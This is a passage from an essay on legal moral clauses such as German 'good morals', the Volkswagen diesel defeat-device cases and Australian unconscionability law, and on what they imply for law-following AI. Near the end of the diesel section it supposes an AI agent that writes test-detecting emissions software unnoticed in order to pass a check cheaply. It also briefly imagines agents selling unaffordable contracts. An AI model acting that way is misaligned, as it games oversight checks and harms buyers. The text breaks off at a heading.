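The judges began with the decency formula but added that its content depended on class and changed with the class character of the state. They held that good morals were now what the mass of working people considered just, and that this could be learned from the will those people expressed through the state, their instrument of power. Like the Nazi judges, they appealed to the people and then let the government decide what the people thought, although their purpose was to protect a plan and not to exclude people because of their ancestry.

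Hilde Benjamin, the vice-president of East Germany's Supreme Court, criticised the judgment at a conference of judges in November 1951. She objected to the judges' use of the decency formula, not to their view of class. The new state had approved the statute, she argued, but it had never approved the Reich Court's interpretation of it, and progressive judges should find the new content in the statute directly. In her view, judges did not need the formula to read the state's policy into the statute.

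For general clauses, this history weakens the argument from legitimacy for law-following AI. An elected parliament had enacted section 138, and the established courts interpreted it. An agent that took the meaning of good morals from those courts would have treated the coffee merchant's contract as void in 1935 and the toy seller's as void about fifteen years later, following the law each time.

### Lüth and the constitutional anchor

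West Germany's answer came from a case in which judges had again applied good morals badly. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. Lüth feared that Harlan's return would revive distrust of Germany abroad. The film's producer and distributor sued. As the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Lüth and Elfes* recounts, the Hamburg court held that the boycott call was intentional harm contrary to good morals. It reasoned that no court had convicted Harlan, so nobody could lawfully impair his ability to work, and that Lüth's opinion of him was irrelevant. The court forbade Lüth to repeat the call.

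Lüth complained to the constitutional court that this violated his freedom of opinion. Basic rights bind the state, but his opponents were private companies, so it was not obvious that he could rely on one. The Federal Constitutional Court (1958) decided in his favour. It held that basic rights are primarily defences against the state, but that they also express an objective order of values that applies to every area of law. They affect private law indirectly, and judges can apply them there mainly through the general clauses. A civil court that ignores this influence may itself violate a basic right.

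In practice, a judge deciding whether something offends good morals must now ask what the Basic Law protects on each side. In its 1993 decision on the daughter who guaranteed her father's debts, the Federal Constitutional Court called the basic rights "guidelines" for the general clauses. The BGH's wording has changed too. According to de Vries, courts now ask whether a transaction's content, motive and purpose, taken together, make it incompatible with the fundamental values of the *legal and moral* order.

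The Basic Law forbids disadvantaging people because of their descent, faith or supposed race, so a court that reasoned today as the Hamburg court did in 1935 would break the constitution, whatever most customers thought. Kischko states the general principle that judges, because they are bound by law, may draw on prevailing morality only where it does not conflict with the values of the legal order. A basic right therefore prevails over popular opinion when the two plainly conflict, a question the decency formula did not settle.

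### Sex, marriage and the same few words

Cases on sexual morality show how much the clause's application can still change after courts have tied it to a constitution. For many years the BGH tended to presume that a married man who left his property to his lover did so to reward her for sex, which made the will immoral unless she could show a better motive. In 1970 it gave up this presumption, so the person who attacks the will must now prove the immoral purpose. Judges, and much of the country, had come to regard relationships outside marriage differently, while section 138 and the relevant parts of the Basic Law, which protect marriage and the family as well as the freedom to dispose of one's property by will, had stayed the same.

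German courts used to treat an agreement to pay for sex as immoral and void, so a client could refuse to pay afterwards and the prostitute had no claim. Her legal position was therefore weakest against the clients who exploited her. Parliament changed this with the Prostitution Act of 2002, which lets her sue for the agreed fee once she has performed, though a client still cannot sue for sex. Kischko uses the Act as an example of how a legislature can remove a subject from the good-morals clause by regulating it.

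The Act has a date and a text that everyone could read before relying on it, whereas a court changed the law on wills while deciding a dispute about an existing will. A testator who died in 1968 and one who died in 1971 might have written the same sentence for the same reason, but the women they wanted to benefit would have had very different prospects.

Courts have sometimes interpreted the constitution to fit popular morality instead of using it to correct that morality. In May 1957, eight months before *Lüth*, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the criminal ban on sex between men, which the Nazi government had made harsher in 1935. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, has a translation. The complainant argued that the 1935 version came from Nazi racial doctrine and had no place in a free democracy. The court rejected this argument and also held that homosexual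 acts offended the moral law, which the Basic Law names as one of the limits on the free development of personality. Parliament repealed most of the ban in 1969.

So the anchor is partly a reference to morality. Kischko notes that lawyers now give the moral law in the Basic Law hardly any independent effect, but in 1957 the court took it seriously. The court had the same catalogue of basic rights that later judges used to protect gay men.

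### Does the constitution decide whose morality counts?

The Basic Law does so in part. It excludes certain answers, which alone is a large improvement on a formula that fitted every regime. It also gives a losing party a way to press a moral argument, and it requires judges to name the interest they are protecting instead of appealing to what decent people in general think. Lüth could point to a written right, and the judges then had to explain why a film company's business should outweigh it.

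But many disputes remain, as conflicts between two protected freedoms. Lüth's right to speak conflicted with other people's freedom to work and trade. In the case of the debt guarantee, the bank and the daughter could both appeal to private autonomy, and two courts that read the same constitution disagreed. Judges must then decide which freedom weighs more, instead of what fair and just people think of the bank's conduct, and Haberstumpf's point about the judges' sense of justice applies to that decision as well.

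The list of values has also grown. Kischko includes German basic rights, European basic rights and market freedoms, human rights, secondary EU law, the principles behind ordinary statutes, and shared moral views. Some scholars propose a "flexible system", in which the judge adds up all relevant factors and no value has a fixed rank. This may well be an accurate account of what judges do, but a judge can't use it to predict the outcome.

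One objection to any appeal to shared morality is that modern societies no longer share one. Kischko answers that when opinion changes, a new consensus replaces the old one. This is plausible for fraud or slavery, but much less so for wills and sex. He adds that pluralism seems to work only in societies that are fairly homogeneous in ethnicity and culture, and cites the break-up of Yugoslavia and the civil war in Afghanistan. Two wars are very weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the claim would be a bad reason for a court to prefer the majority's moral views.

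How much the constitution helps a court therefore depends on the case. A court could decide the father's claim for his €50,000 fairly confidently, since his daughter's promise restricts her choice of husband on religious grounds and a basic right protects that choice. The case of the widow's house is harder because the Basic Law gives the court a reason to protect a weak party against a much stronger one but does not specify whether a price becomes immoral at half the market value or at a third.

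## Damages for intentional harm contrary to good morals, and the diesel cases

Section 138 deals with transactions, so the widow can use it only against the dealer who bought her house. If a neighbour had given the dealer her name for a commission, knowing how the dealer would use it, she would have no contract with the neighbour for a court to hold void. She might still have a claim against the neighbour under section 826 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who harms another person "intentionally and in a manner offending common decency" to pay for the damage. "Common decency" here means good morals, and courts apply the same decency formula as under section 138.

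### The hole in German tort law

The rest of German tort law protects a narrower set of interests. Under section 823, a person who intentionally or negligently harms someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must pay compensation, according to the English text in a later diesel ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025). The list does not include money as such. If a builder carelessly cuts a power cable, he must pay the farmer whose eggs spoil in the incubator, because eggs are property, but he owes nothing to the language school next door that loses only the income from a day's cancelled lessons.

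The second paragraph of section 823 adds liability for breaking a statute that protects the injured person, such as the criminal ban on fraud. Someone who has lost only money therefore needs such a statute. If there is none, section 826 is usually the last resort, because it covers every kind of damage, including purely financial loss.

In return, the claimant has to pass a demanding test. People deliberately cause each other financial loss all the time, as when a baker opens a shop opposite another baker, hoping to take his customers. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) explained the test in its leading decision on Volkswagen's diesel cars, *Urteil VI ZR 252/19* (2020). The conduct must be *especially reprehensible* because of its aim, its means, the attitude it reveals or its consequences; a breach of duty that causes a loss is generally not enough.

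The wrongdoer must also have intended the damage, meaning that he foresaw it, or at least thought it possible, and accepted it. He need not know who will suffer it or how many people will. But if he merely should have known, he was negligent, and section 826 does not apply, even if the facts were obvious. This is stricter than the test for usury-like transactions, where carelessness can be enough.

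### A car that recognised its test

On 10 January 2014 a man bought a used VW Sharan from a car dealer for €31,490. Its EA189 diesel engine could feed part of its exhaust back into itself to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides. The engine software detected when the car was undergoing the official bench test and recirculated more exhaust then than on the road. The car met the legal limits only in test mode, and the authorities had approved the model based on that test.

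Volkswagen publicly admitted in September 2015 that it had used such software. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) ordered it to remove the software, and the buyer had his car updated in February 2017. That September he asked Volkswagen for his money back, though his only contract was with the dealer. As Otte-Gräbener (2020) explains in *„Abgasskandal“-Entscheidungen des BGH*, claims against sellers expire quickly, so buyers in his position generally sued the manufacturer in tort. When the BGH decided his case on 25 May 2020, about 60,000 individual cases were pending, according to a Volkswagen statement reported in The Brussels Times' *Dieselgate*.

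Volkswagen wanted to build cars more cheaply and make more profit, which the law permits, but the court found its conduct reprehensible because of how it pursued that aim. The people responsible for engine development had made, or at least approved, a strategic decision to obtain approvals by deceiving the KBA. The company carried out this plan for years and sold more than a million affected cars in Germany. The court thought this showed indifference to the rules that protect public health and the environment, and to what might happen to buyers.

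But Volkswagen had deceived the KBA, so the court still had to connect that deception to the buyers. Most people who buy a car have no definite beliefs about its type approval, so it is hard to say that Volkswagen made them believe something false. Lawyers disagreed about whether a manufacturer who puts a car on the market implicitly states that it is lawful, but the BGH held that it did not have to decide this. Buyers cannot check an engine's software, so they have to trust the manufacturer to follow the rules, and the approval procedure entitles them to that trust. Volkswagen had deliberately exploited it, which the court considered equivalent to deceiving the buyers directly.

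The moral clause made the most difference in this part of the judgment. A court applying the criminal ban on fraud would have had to find that someone deceived the buyer and that the buyer believed something false as a result. Under section 826, the BGH could judge the scheme as a whole.

A company has no mind of its own, so the claim depended on whether someone sufficiently senior had the required knowledge and intent. The buyer alleged that an engine technician had warned the head of engine development in 2011, and Volkswagen did not properly dispute this. The BGH held that Volkswagen had to explain how it had divided responsibilities internally and what its own investigation had found, because there were good reasons to suspect that the board knew and an outsider could hardly prove it. Volkswagen had not done so, and the court accepted that the board knew.

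### An unwanted car as damage

Volkswagen argued that the buyer had suffered no loss, because he had been able to drive the car throughout and the update had removed the software. The BGH replied that an unwanted contract can itself be the damage, even if the car was worth its price. It added that the purchase must also seem unreasonable by ordinary commercial opinion, which excludes buyers who simply change their minds. This purchase met that test, because the authorities could have restricted or banned the use of the car once they discovered the software, and nobody could have known in 2014 whether a repair would be possible. The 2017 update did not undo the damage, because the purchase had been unwanted when he made it.

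The buyer could therefore return the car and get his money back, less the value of the use he had had from it. The appeal court estimated that a Sharan lasts 300,000 kilometres. This one had done 20,000 when he bought it, which left 280,000, and he had driven 52,229 of them:

31,490 × 52,229 ÷ 280,000 = €5,873.90

Volkswagen had to pay him the remaining €25,616.10, plus interest. He objected that the deduction encourages manufacturers to drag out lawsuits. The formula partly supports this objection, because he would have received only about €9,000 if he had driven 200,000 kilometres before the final hearing on the facts. The BGH answered that damages exist to compensate, and that refusing the deduction would bring them close to punitive damages, which are foreign to German law.

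### Late buyers and temperature windows

Two months later, the BGH rejected the claim of a man who had bought his car after Volkswagen's public announcement of 22 September 2015, but it confirmed that the company had acted immorally towards unsuspecting early buyers (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024). In a similar case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2021) said that judges must consider everything the wrongdoer did up to the moment when the particular buyer suffered damage, which matters most if the wrongdoer has visibly changed its behaviour in the meantime. Volkswagen had done so by making the announcement, and the court extended this reasoning to the group's other brands.

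So if two neighbours owned identical Sharans with the same illegal software, one bought in August 2015 and the other that October, only the August buyer could use section 826. This difference makes more sense if the clause is aimed at bad conduct than if it protects buyers from bad cars, because a company that has admitted what it did is no longer exploiting its customers' ignorance in the same way.

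The other important limit concerns a less blatant device, the *temperature window*, which is software that reduces exhaust recirculation when the outside air is cold. In one Volkswagen the threshold was 12 degrees Celsius, above Germany's average annual temperature. Carmakers say that such software protects the engine. EU law does allow a defeat device (a feature that weakens emission control in normal use) if the engine needs it to prevent damage and operate safely, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets this exception strictly.

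The Bundesgerichtshof held in *Beschluss VI ZR 433/19* (2021) that a temperature window is not immoral in itself, even if the manufacturer fits it to cut costs and increase profits. The conduct is immoral only if the people responsible at least knew they were using an illegal device and accepted this, and if further circumstances make their conduct especially reprehensible. The court's *Urteil vom 13. Januar 2022* (2022) applied the same test to cars that had the window from the start and to cars that received it in an update.

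The distinction depends on what each device reveals about its designers. Software that detects the test has hardly any honest purpose. A temperature window works the same way on the test bench as on the road, and an engineer could sincerely, if wrongly, have thought it lawful. Some buyers faced both limits, as in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Herstellerhaftung bei Erwerb eines vom Dieselskandal betroffenen Gebrauchtwagens* (2021), where the buyer had bought the car after the disclosure and the update had replaced the test software with a temperature window.

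### A duty that requires no bad faith

Manufacturers must supply each new car with a certificate that it complies with EU law. In May 2020 the BGH had also considered whether the rules on these certificates protect buyers, so that a breach would give them a claim under the second paragraph of section 823. It held that the rules do not protect a buyer's interest in avoiding an unwanted contract, and thought this so clear that it did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

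In March 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view of the rules. It held in *C-100/21*, a case against Mercedes-Benz, that they protect the individual buyer against the manufacturer. Member states must therefore give buyers a right to compensation if an illegal defeat device has caused them damage.

The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) applied this ruling in its *Urteil VIa ZR 335/21* of 26 June 2023. The claimant had bought a used Volkswagen in November 2017. The car had a temperature window, but the KBA had examined that type of engine without ordering a recall. The appeal court had considered itself bound by the car's type approval. The BGH disagreed and sent the case back. It held that a buyer can claim the *difference damage*, the amount by which the illegal device made the car worth less than the buyer paid. Courts must set this at between 5 and 15 per cent of the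 price. Negligence is enough, and courts presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

But a buyer who relies on these rules cannot return the car. The BGH had taken this view in 2020 and kept to it, because it considers a culpable breach of a protective statute less serious than intentional immoral harm. At the Sharan's price, the buyer would receive between €1,574.50 and €4,723.50.

The deduction for use also works differently, since it applies only to the extent that the buyer's use and the car's resale value together exceed what the car was really worth at purchase. Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 and the court sets his damage at €3,000, so the car was really worth €27,000. If he has had €15,000 worth of use and could still sell the car for €10,000, he has gained €25,000 and keeps the whole €3,000. If he could sell it for €14,000, he has gained €29,000, which is €2,000 more than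 the car was worth, so his compensation falls to €1,000.

The 2023 judgment let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that they had made an unavoidable mistake about the law. They could argue that the authority had approved the device, or would have done so if asked. Volkswagen relied on this *hypothetical approval* against two buyers in the Regional Court of Ravensburg. The court saw no claim under section 826, partly because the devices were not "manifestly unlawful" in the sense of the BGH's decisions, but thought both buyers might have one under section 823. It asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the defence and the limits on damages were compatible with EU law.

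On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the defence to the extent that it relied on an approval, real or hypothetical. An authority may approve a type of car without knowing about the device, and if approval were an excuse, no buyer of a car that matched its approved type could get compensation. The court also held that a manufacturer is liable for an illegal device it installs in a later update, as happened with one of the two buyers' cars. It accepted the deduction for use and the 15 per cent cap, provided the compensation remains adequate, which the national court must check.

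Claims Journal (2025) reported that Volkswagen expected the ruling to have little effect because only a few diesel cases were still pending in Germany. But in April 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof (2026) was still sending diesel cases back to lower courts so that buyers could argue for difference damage.

### What section 826 added to an existing ban

The diesel cases are weaker evidence than they seem that moral clauses can close the lawful-harm gap. A 2007 EU regulation had banned defeat devices, with a few exceptions, so Volkswagen's test software was illegal before any German judge called it immoral. Section 826 added a remedy for the buyers, which was valuable in 2020 because the EU court did not recognise the more precise right until nearly three years later. But a law-following AI would have refused to write the software because of the ban alone.

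Section 826 does not require a breach of any other law, so in principle it also applies to conduct that no statute prohibits, such as the neighbour's. But if a carmaker that knowingly seeks profit from an illegal temperature window has not necessarily acted immorally, much lawful but harsh business conduct will probably not count as immoral either.

The requirement of intent may also become harder to meet as companies delegate work to AI agents. A manufacturer might tell an agent to get an engine through the emissions test as cheaply as possible, and the agent might write a switch like Volkswagen's without any employee noticing. Nobody at the company would have intended to harm the buyers, and a court would have trouble attributing the agent's plan to the company under a provision written for human wrongdoers. Under the type-approval rules, however, the court would presume that the manufacturer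 was negligent, and the buyer would not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

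## Unconscionable bargains and Australia's ban on unconscionable conduct

In Australia the widow would appeal to conscience instead of good morals. The idea comes from *equity*, a body of law that judges of the English Court of Chancery developed to stop people from enforcing their legal rights when doing so would be against conscience. Equity is not set out in a code, so judges take its principles from earlier cases and apply them to everything that passed between the parties. In *Unconscionability*, a lecture he gave as Chief Justice of Australia's Federal Court, Allsop (2019) insists that equity has rules and structure and is "not a formless void of intuition and moral emotion", though its method sounds even looser than section 138.

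A bargain is *unconscionable* in equity if one party was at a special disadvantage and the other, who knew or ought to have known of it, took unfair advantage of it. The disadvantage must seriously impair the weaker party's ability to judge her own interests. A tenant who will lose her shop unless she signs a new lease by Monday has little bargaining power, but she may understand the lease well, and equity will usually not intervene.

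### A guarantee signed at home

The High Court, Australia's highest court, explained this test in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). Mr and Mrs Amadio were Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education. Their son ran a building company that looked successful but was deep in debt. The bank told him it would raise the company's overdraft if his parents gave security. He told them they would be guaranteeing about A$50,000 for six months. The document made them liable for everything the company owed or would ever owe, and gave the bank a mortgage over their property.

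The branch manager brought the papers to the parents' home and did not explain them, though he corrected the son about the six months. The parents signed without reading. The bank let the overdraft grow from A$189,000 to A$270,000. The company soon went into liquidation, and the bank demanded payment from the parents.

The High Court released the parents from the whole guarantee, including the A$50,000 they had expected to risk. Justice Deane noted that the bank had its own reasons for wanting the signatures, since one of its subsidiaries was in a joint venture with the son's company. The manager knew that nobody advising the parents had read the document, and he should have realised from the remark about six months that they misunderstood it. Deane held that in equity such wilful ignorance counts as knowledge, but he expressly cleared the manager of dishonesty.

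German courts, by contrast, focus on whether a relative who guarantees a debt could ever pay it. That test might not have protected the Amadios, because they owned property. The Australian court worked out what the bank manager had seen and ignored, so it could protect guarantors who owned property.

The judges disagreed about whether the parents were under a special disadvantage. *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* (2025), by Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, recounts that Chief Justice Gibbs thought they were not. He still ruled for them because the bank had not disclosed unusual features of the son's account. Justice Dawson would have let the bank enforce the guarantee.

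### Lenders who never met the borrower

Jeffrey Stubbings had no job and no regular income when he decided to buy a third house. His first two were worth about A$770,000 together, and he owed about A$240,000 on them, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Unconscionable conduct* (2022). The new loan was for A$1,059,000 at 10 per cent a year, rising to 17 per cent on default, according to CommBar Matters' *No Money for JAMS*. Even at the lower rate, the interest came to A$8,825 a month.

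The lenders practised *asset-based lending*, in which a lender relies on the value of the security rather than the borrower's ability to repay. They lent to a company with no assets that Stubbings owned, and he guaranteed the loan, with all three houses as security. Lending to a company kept the loan outside consumer credit law. The company defaulted on the third month's interest, and the lenders moved to enforce their mortgages.

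The lenders never dealt with Stubbings directly. A law firm acted for them and dealt with him through an intermediary. The firm prepared certificates stating that he had received independent legal and financial advice, and referred him to the lawyer and accountant who were to sign them. An appeal court in Victoria thought that the firm could rely on these certificates and that it did not know how desperate his situation was.

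The High Court of Australia's summary of its unanimous ruling, *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd & Ors* (2022), explains why the court disagreed. The firm did not know all of Stubbings' circumstances, but it understood well enough that he was vulnerable and would probably lose money. The danger of the loan was obvious to the firm but not to him. The trial judge had been entitled to treat the certificates as "window dressing".

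So a lender cannot protect itself by arranging its business in a way that keeps it from learning about its borrowers. The same would presumably apply if the lender divided the work among several AI agents and none of them saw the borrower's whole situation.

### How much bad faith does equity require?

The wrongdoing in *Amadio* and *Stubbings* was fairly passive, but some other decisions use much stronger language. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), the High Court rejected a gambler's claim to recover his losses from a casino and required proof of a predatory state of mind. Bigwood and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with *Amadio*, where the manager had merely closed his eyes. They complain that judges now speak of exploitation, victimisation and predation without defining any of them.

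*Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998) looks even less like predation. An elderly grazier let his favourite nephew have land worth A$696,811 for A$150,000. A doctor had examined the grazier and found him of sound mind, and no court found that the nephew had schemed against the rest of the family. Three of the five High Court judges still held that the nephew could not in good conscience keep the full benefit, because his uncle was so attached to him that the two had dealt on unequal terms.

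Bigwood and colleagues would extend the doctrine to a stronger party who knows of the other's special disadvantage and carelessly fails to take reasonable steps to avoid exploiting it unfairly. They call this "transactional neglect". The proposal is hardly radical, since German courts already treat carelessness as enough in usury-like transactions. But it fits poorly with the word "conscience", because we don't usually think a careless person has acted against theirs.

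### The American defence

American courts inherited the same equitable tradition, but the best-known American rule on unconscionability is in a statute, section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The Code is a model law that nearly every state has adopted, and this section applies to sales of goods. If a court finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable when the parties made it, the court may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit how the clause applies. The section does not define "unconscionable". According to the official comment, its purpose is to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to disturb the allocation of risks because one side had more bargaining power.

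The leading case is *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), from Washington, D.C. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on instalments from the same store since 1957. In 1962 the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she was raising seven children on a government payment of $218 a month. She soon fell behind on her payments, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. By then she had paid about $1,400 of the roughly $1,800 that all her purchases cost.

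The store relied on a *cross-collateral clause*, which spread each payment over all the items on her account, so that she owned none of them until she had paid for them all. Suppose a customer owes $20 on a bed and then buys a table for $180. If she pays $100, the store credits $10 to the bed and $90 to the table. The $100 would have more than paid off the bed, but she still owes $10 on it, so the store can repossess both items if she misses a payment.

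The federal appeals court held that a contract could be unconscionable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. It did not decide whether this contract was unconscionable, and sent the case back for findings of fact. The court relied on the common law because section 2-302 was not yet in force in the District when Williams signed.

American courts have since split the test in two. *Procedural* unconscionability concerns how the parties reached the agreement, for instance whether a clause was in tiny print or the salesman rushed the buyer. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns the terms themselves. Most courts require some of each but apply a *sliding scale*, so that the worse the terms are, the less the weaker party has to prove about how she came to accept them, and vice versa. The German presumption from an especially gross disproportion works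 similarly, but with a numerical threshold.

In 1969, a New York court ruled on a contract with extremely one-sided terms. A couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900 for a freezer worth at most $300, and credit charges and other extras took the total above $1,200. They had already paid about $620. The court let them keep the freezer and pay nothing more, so the seller received about double the freezer's value. A German court would normally have held the whole contract void.

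Canada's Supreme Court took a broad view of unconscionability in *Uber v Heller* (2020). A food-delivery driver in Ontario could dispute his status only through arbitration in the Netherlands, at an initial cost of about US$14,500. The majority held the arbitration clause unconscionable because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was improvident. It did not require Uber to have known of any weakness in the driver.

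### Leff's objection

The law professor Arthur Leff introduced the terms "procedural" and "substantive" in *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967), an attack on section 2-302. He argued that the section lets a judge strike down a contract by calling it "unconscionable," which expresses the judge's disapproval without explaining what was wrong with the contract.

The Williams case shows what Leff meant. If the fault lay in the cross-collateral clause, the store should delete it from every contract, including those with rich customers. If the fault lay in selling a stereo to a woman who lived on $218 a month, the store should refuse credit to poor people, many of whom would resent it. A shopkeeper who read the judgment would not know which to do. Haberstumpf made a similar complaint about the decency formula, but Leff's is more practical because he was thinking of the next seller as well as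 the judge.

The usual reply is that decisions fall into groups over time, and lawyers can reason from the groups. Equity has many such groups. Allsop describes a nearly deaf man of little education who signed away an inheritance he did not understand. He also describes a man so infatuated with a woman that he gave her A$58,000 for a house after she manufactured a crisis about losing her home. Australian courts undid both transactions. From these cases, a lawyer can say a good deal about how the law would treat someone who exploits a lonely widower, even though "unconscionable" has no definition.

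The reply works better for which kinds of fact matter than for how much of them is enough. In *Blomley v Ryan* (1956), an elderly man sold his grazing land for £25,000 just after several days of heavy drinking, though he had earlier asked for more. Two High Court judges agreed that the contract could not stand. Justice Kitto dissented because he thought the man could judge his own interests and was simply tired of running the property and wanted to live in town. All three knew that drunkenness could make a sale unconscionable. They disagreed about whether this man was still muddled when he agreed to the price, which no list of earlier cases could have settled.

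### From an escape route to a prohibition

In equity and under section 2-302, the weaker party has to challenge the bargain, and if she succeeds she escapes some or all of it. Australia has gone further and made unconscionable conduct in business unlawful. Section 20 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids a person in trade or commerce to act unconscionably in the sense that judges have developed in equity. Section 21 forbids unconscionable conduct in connection with goods or services, and is not limited to the equitable meaning. Section 22 lists matters for the judge to consider, such as the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer could understand the documents, any pressure or unfair tactics, and what the goods would have cost elsewhere.

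Under the statute, a victim can obtain damages or have the court rewrite the contract. The regulator can also sue for a civil penalty, and under section 21 it can challenge a whole system of selling without identifying any individual victim. Allsop thinks this changes how courts use the word "unconscionable". Courts of equity used it to decide whether a transaction should stand, while courts applying the statute use it to denounce and punish someone's conduct.

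A dealer who buys houses as a business acts in trade, so if the widow's sale was unconscionable in equity, he has broken section 20 and risks a penalty. A law-following AI would then have to refuse to make the offer. A neighbour who bought the house for himself would risk only losing it, because the statute does not apply outside trade or commerce.

According to Mondaq's *Significant Changes For Australian Competition And Consumer Laws* (2026), Parliament this year doubled the fixed part of the maximum penalty for a company under many provisions of competition and consumer law. These very probably include the ban on unconscionable conduct, which shared the earlier A$50 million maximum. The maximum is now the greatest of A$100 million per breach, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if a court can't determine the benefit, 30 per cent of adjusted turnover during the breach. A company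 that gained A$60 million could face a penalty of up to A$180 million.

### What conscience means in the statute

Once penalties depended on the word "unconscionable", judges began to disagree about how bad the conduct had to be. In 2013 Victoria's Court of Appeal required a "moral taint" and approved the term "moral obloquy", meaning conduct that deserves disgrace. Judges in New South Wales thought such phrases unhelpful. In the 2018 *Ipstar* case, they asked instead whether conduct departed so far from accepted community standards that it was against good conscience.

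Ipstar supplied satellite broadband to a smaller company, APS, which had claims against Ipstar for faulty equipment. Ipstar rejected the claims, some of which it knew to be valid, and raised APS's prices by 20 per cent to recover what the claims might cost. It did not raise prices for APS's competitors, and it gave no honest answer when APS asked about the increase. The court found this conduct unconscionable, although a supplier is normally free to raise its prices.

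A 2013 ruling by a New South Wales appeal court may matter more for AI. The court held that a company can behave unethically even if no one on its staff knowingly does anything improper, for example through inefficiency or a failure to follow decisions through. In that case, a shopping centre had let kiosks block customers' view of a chip shop, and had ignored its own rules and the tenant's complaints. In the diesel cases, by contrast, the claim against Volkswagen depended on finding someone senior who had the required knowledge and intent. Under the Australian approach, a court could assess what a company did through an AI agent without having to find a guilty employee.

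### Credit at a remote store

*ASIC v Kobelt* (2019) shows how much careful judges can disagree about unconscionable conduct. Lindsay Kobelt ran a general store in Mintabie, a small opal-mining settlement in the far north of South Australia. Most of his credit customers were Anangu, Aboriginal people from nearby communities, many of them poor and with limited literacy and numeracy. He sold them groceries and second-hand cars under a credit system called *book-up*. A customer gave him her bank card and PIN, and when her wages or benefits arrived, he withdrew all or nearly all of the money. He put part of it towards her debt and let her spend the rest, mainly at his store.

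The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, sued Kobelt under a parallel ban on unconscionable conduct in financial services. The High Court ruled for him by four to three.

The majority emphasised that the customers understood the basic arrangement and had chosen it. Book-up let them buy cars that no bank would have financed. It also made their money last until the next payday and gave them a way to turn down relatives who asked for cash. Kobelt had not lied to them or pressured them. Justice Gageler, one of the majority, thought that conduct is unconscionable only if it is so far outside accepted commercial behaviour that it offends conscience.

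The dissenting judges gave the customers' consent much less weight because the customers had hardly any alternatives. Kobelt took control of their whole income, which was more than he needed to secure a debt, and this tied them to his store. On this view, the customers' reasons for accepting book-up showed how vulnerable they were and did not excuse him.

The majority worried that protecting the customers would override a choice that made sense in their lives, while the minority thought that poverty and isolation had left them no real choice. The judges were not really disagreeing about the facts or about whether exploitation is wrong. Section 22 lists bargaining strength as a factor, but it doesn't specify how much weight a judge should give to consent when one side has so little bargaining strength.

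In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court said that judges deciding whether conduct is unconscionable must consider every matter in section 22 that applies to the facts. They must take their values from the statute and the wider law, not from their private morality. These values include honesty, fair dealing with customers and protection for people who can't look after their own interests. But *Kobelt* suggests that judges who start from the same values may still rank them differently.

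The case concerned a college that enrolled students in online courses paid for by government loans. Recruiters had an incentive to sign up unsuitable people, so the college used to telephone new students and remove inactive ones before they became liable for the debt. In 2015, when its income was falling, it dropped these safeguards. All the judges found this unconscionable.

They also upheld the liability of Blake Wills, a senior manager at the parent company who had served as the college's acting chief executive. He could be an accessory if he took part and knew the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, even if he didn't think it was unconscionable. A manager who watches an AI agent sell unaffordable contracts would therefore not avoid liability by having no opinion about whether it was wrong.

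### Optus and ANZ

In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, to pay A$100 million. *Federal Court orders Optus to pay $100m penalty for unconscionable conduct*, a statement by the ACCC, the consumer regulator that brought the case, describes sales staff who pressured more than 400 people at 16 stores into buying phones and contracts between 2019 and 2023. The staff earned commission on the sales. Many customers could not afford or use what they bought. Optus sold four contracts to a deaf customer on a disability pension without explaining the terms in a way the customer could understand. Many victims were First Nations Australians, some from very remote places.

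The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Optus Mobile Pty Limited* (2025) divides the unconscionable conduct into three groups. In the first, Optus pursued 42 people in Mount Isa, Queensland, for debts under contracts that staff appeared to have created fraudulently, even after an internal investigation had raised concerns. The second involved unfair selling, harsh debt collection and failures to check credit and network coverage, and affected 24 customers. The third was a pattern of similar conduct in Darwin, almost all of it while senior managers knew or should have known of the problem. The judge called the conduct "appalling". Telstra, a competitor, had paid A$50 million in 2021 for selling contracts unconscionably to 108 First Nations customers.

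Forged documents and false statements about prices would have been unlawful even without the ban, as Volkswagen's software was. But the ban also let the court condemn otherwise lawful conduct, such as explaining a contract badly to someone who clearly could not understand it, and treat managers' slowness to react as part of the wrong.

The victim in the ANZ case was the government's debt agency, a very different party from the widow. ANZ, a large bank, was helping the agency sell A$14 billion of bonds on 19 April 2023. ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025) explains that the bank sold a large volume of bond futures around the time the bonds were priced, instead of spreading its trades over the day. This pushed the price down. ANZ knew its trading could hurt the agency but did not disclose how much it still had to sell, so the agency had no chance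 to discuss a delay. ASIC estimated the cost to the public at up to A$26 million.

In December 2025 the Federal Court ordered ANZ to pay a penalty of A$80 million for this unconscionable conduct, part of a total of A$250 million for several kinds of misconduct. The government was relying on ANZ's expertise, but a government that sells bonds by the billion is not at a special disadvantage in any ordinary sense. The statutory ban therefore extends well beyond cases such as elderly people signing documents at home. Optus and ANZ both admitted their breaches and agreed with the regulators on penalties to propose, so neither case tested the limits of the standard.

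### A new ban that leaves conscience out

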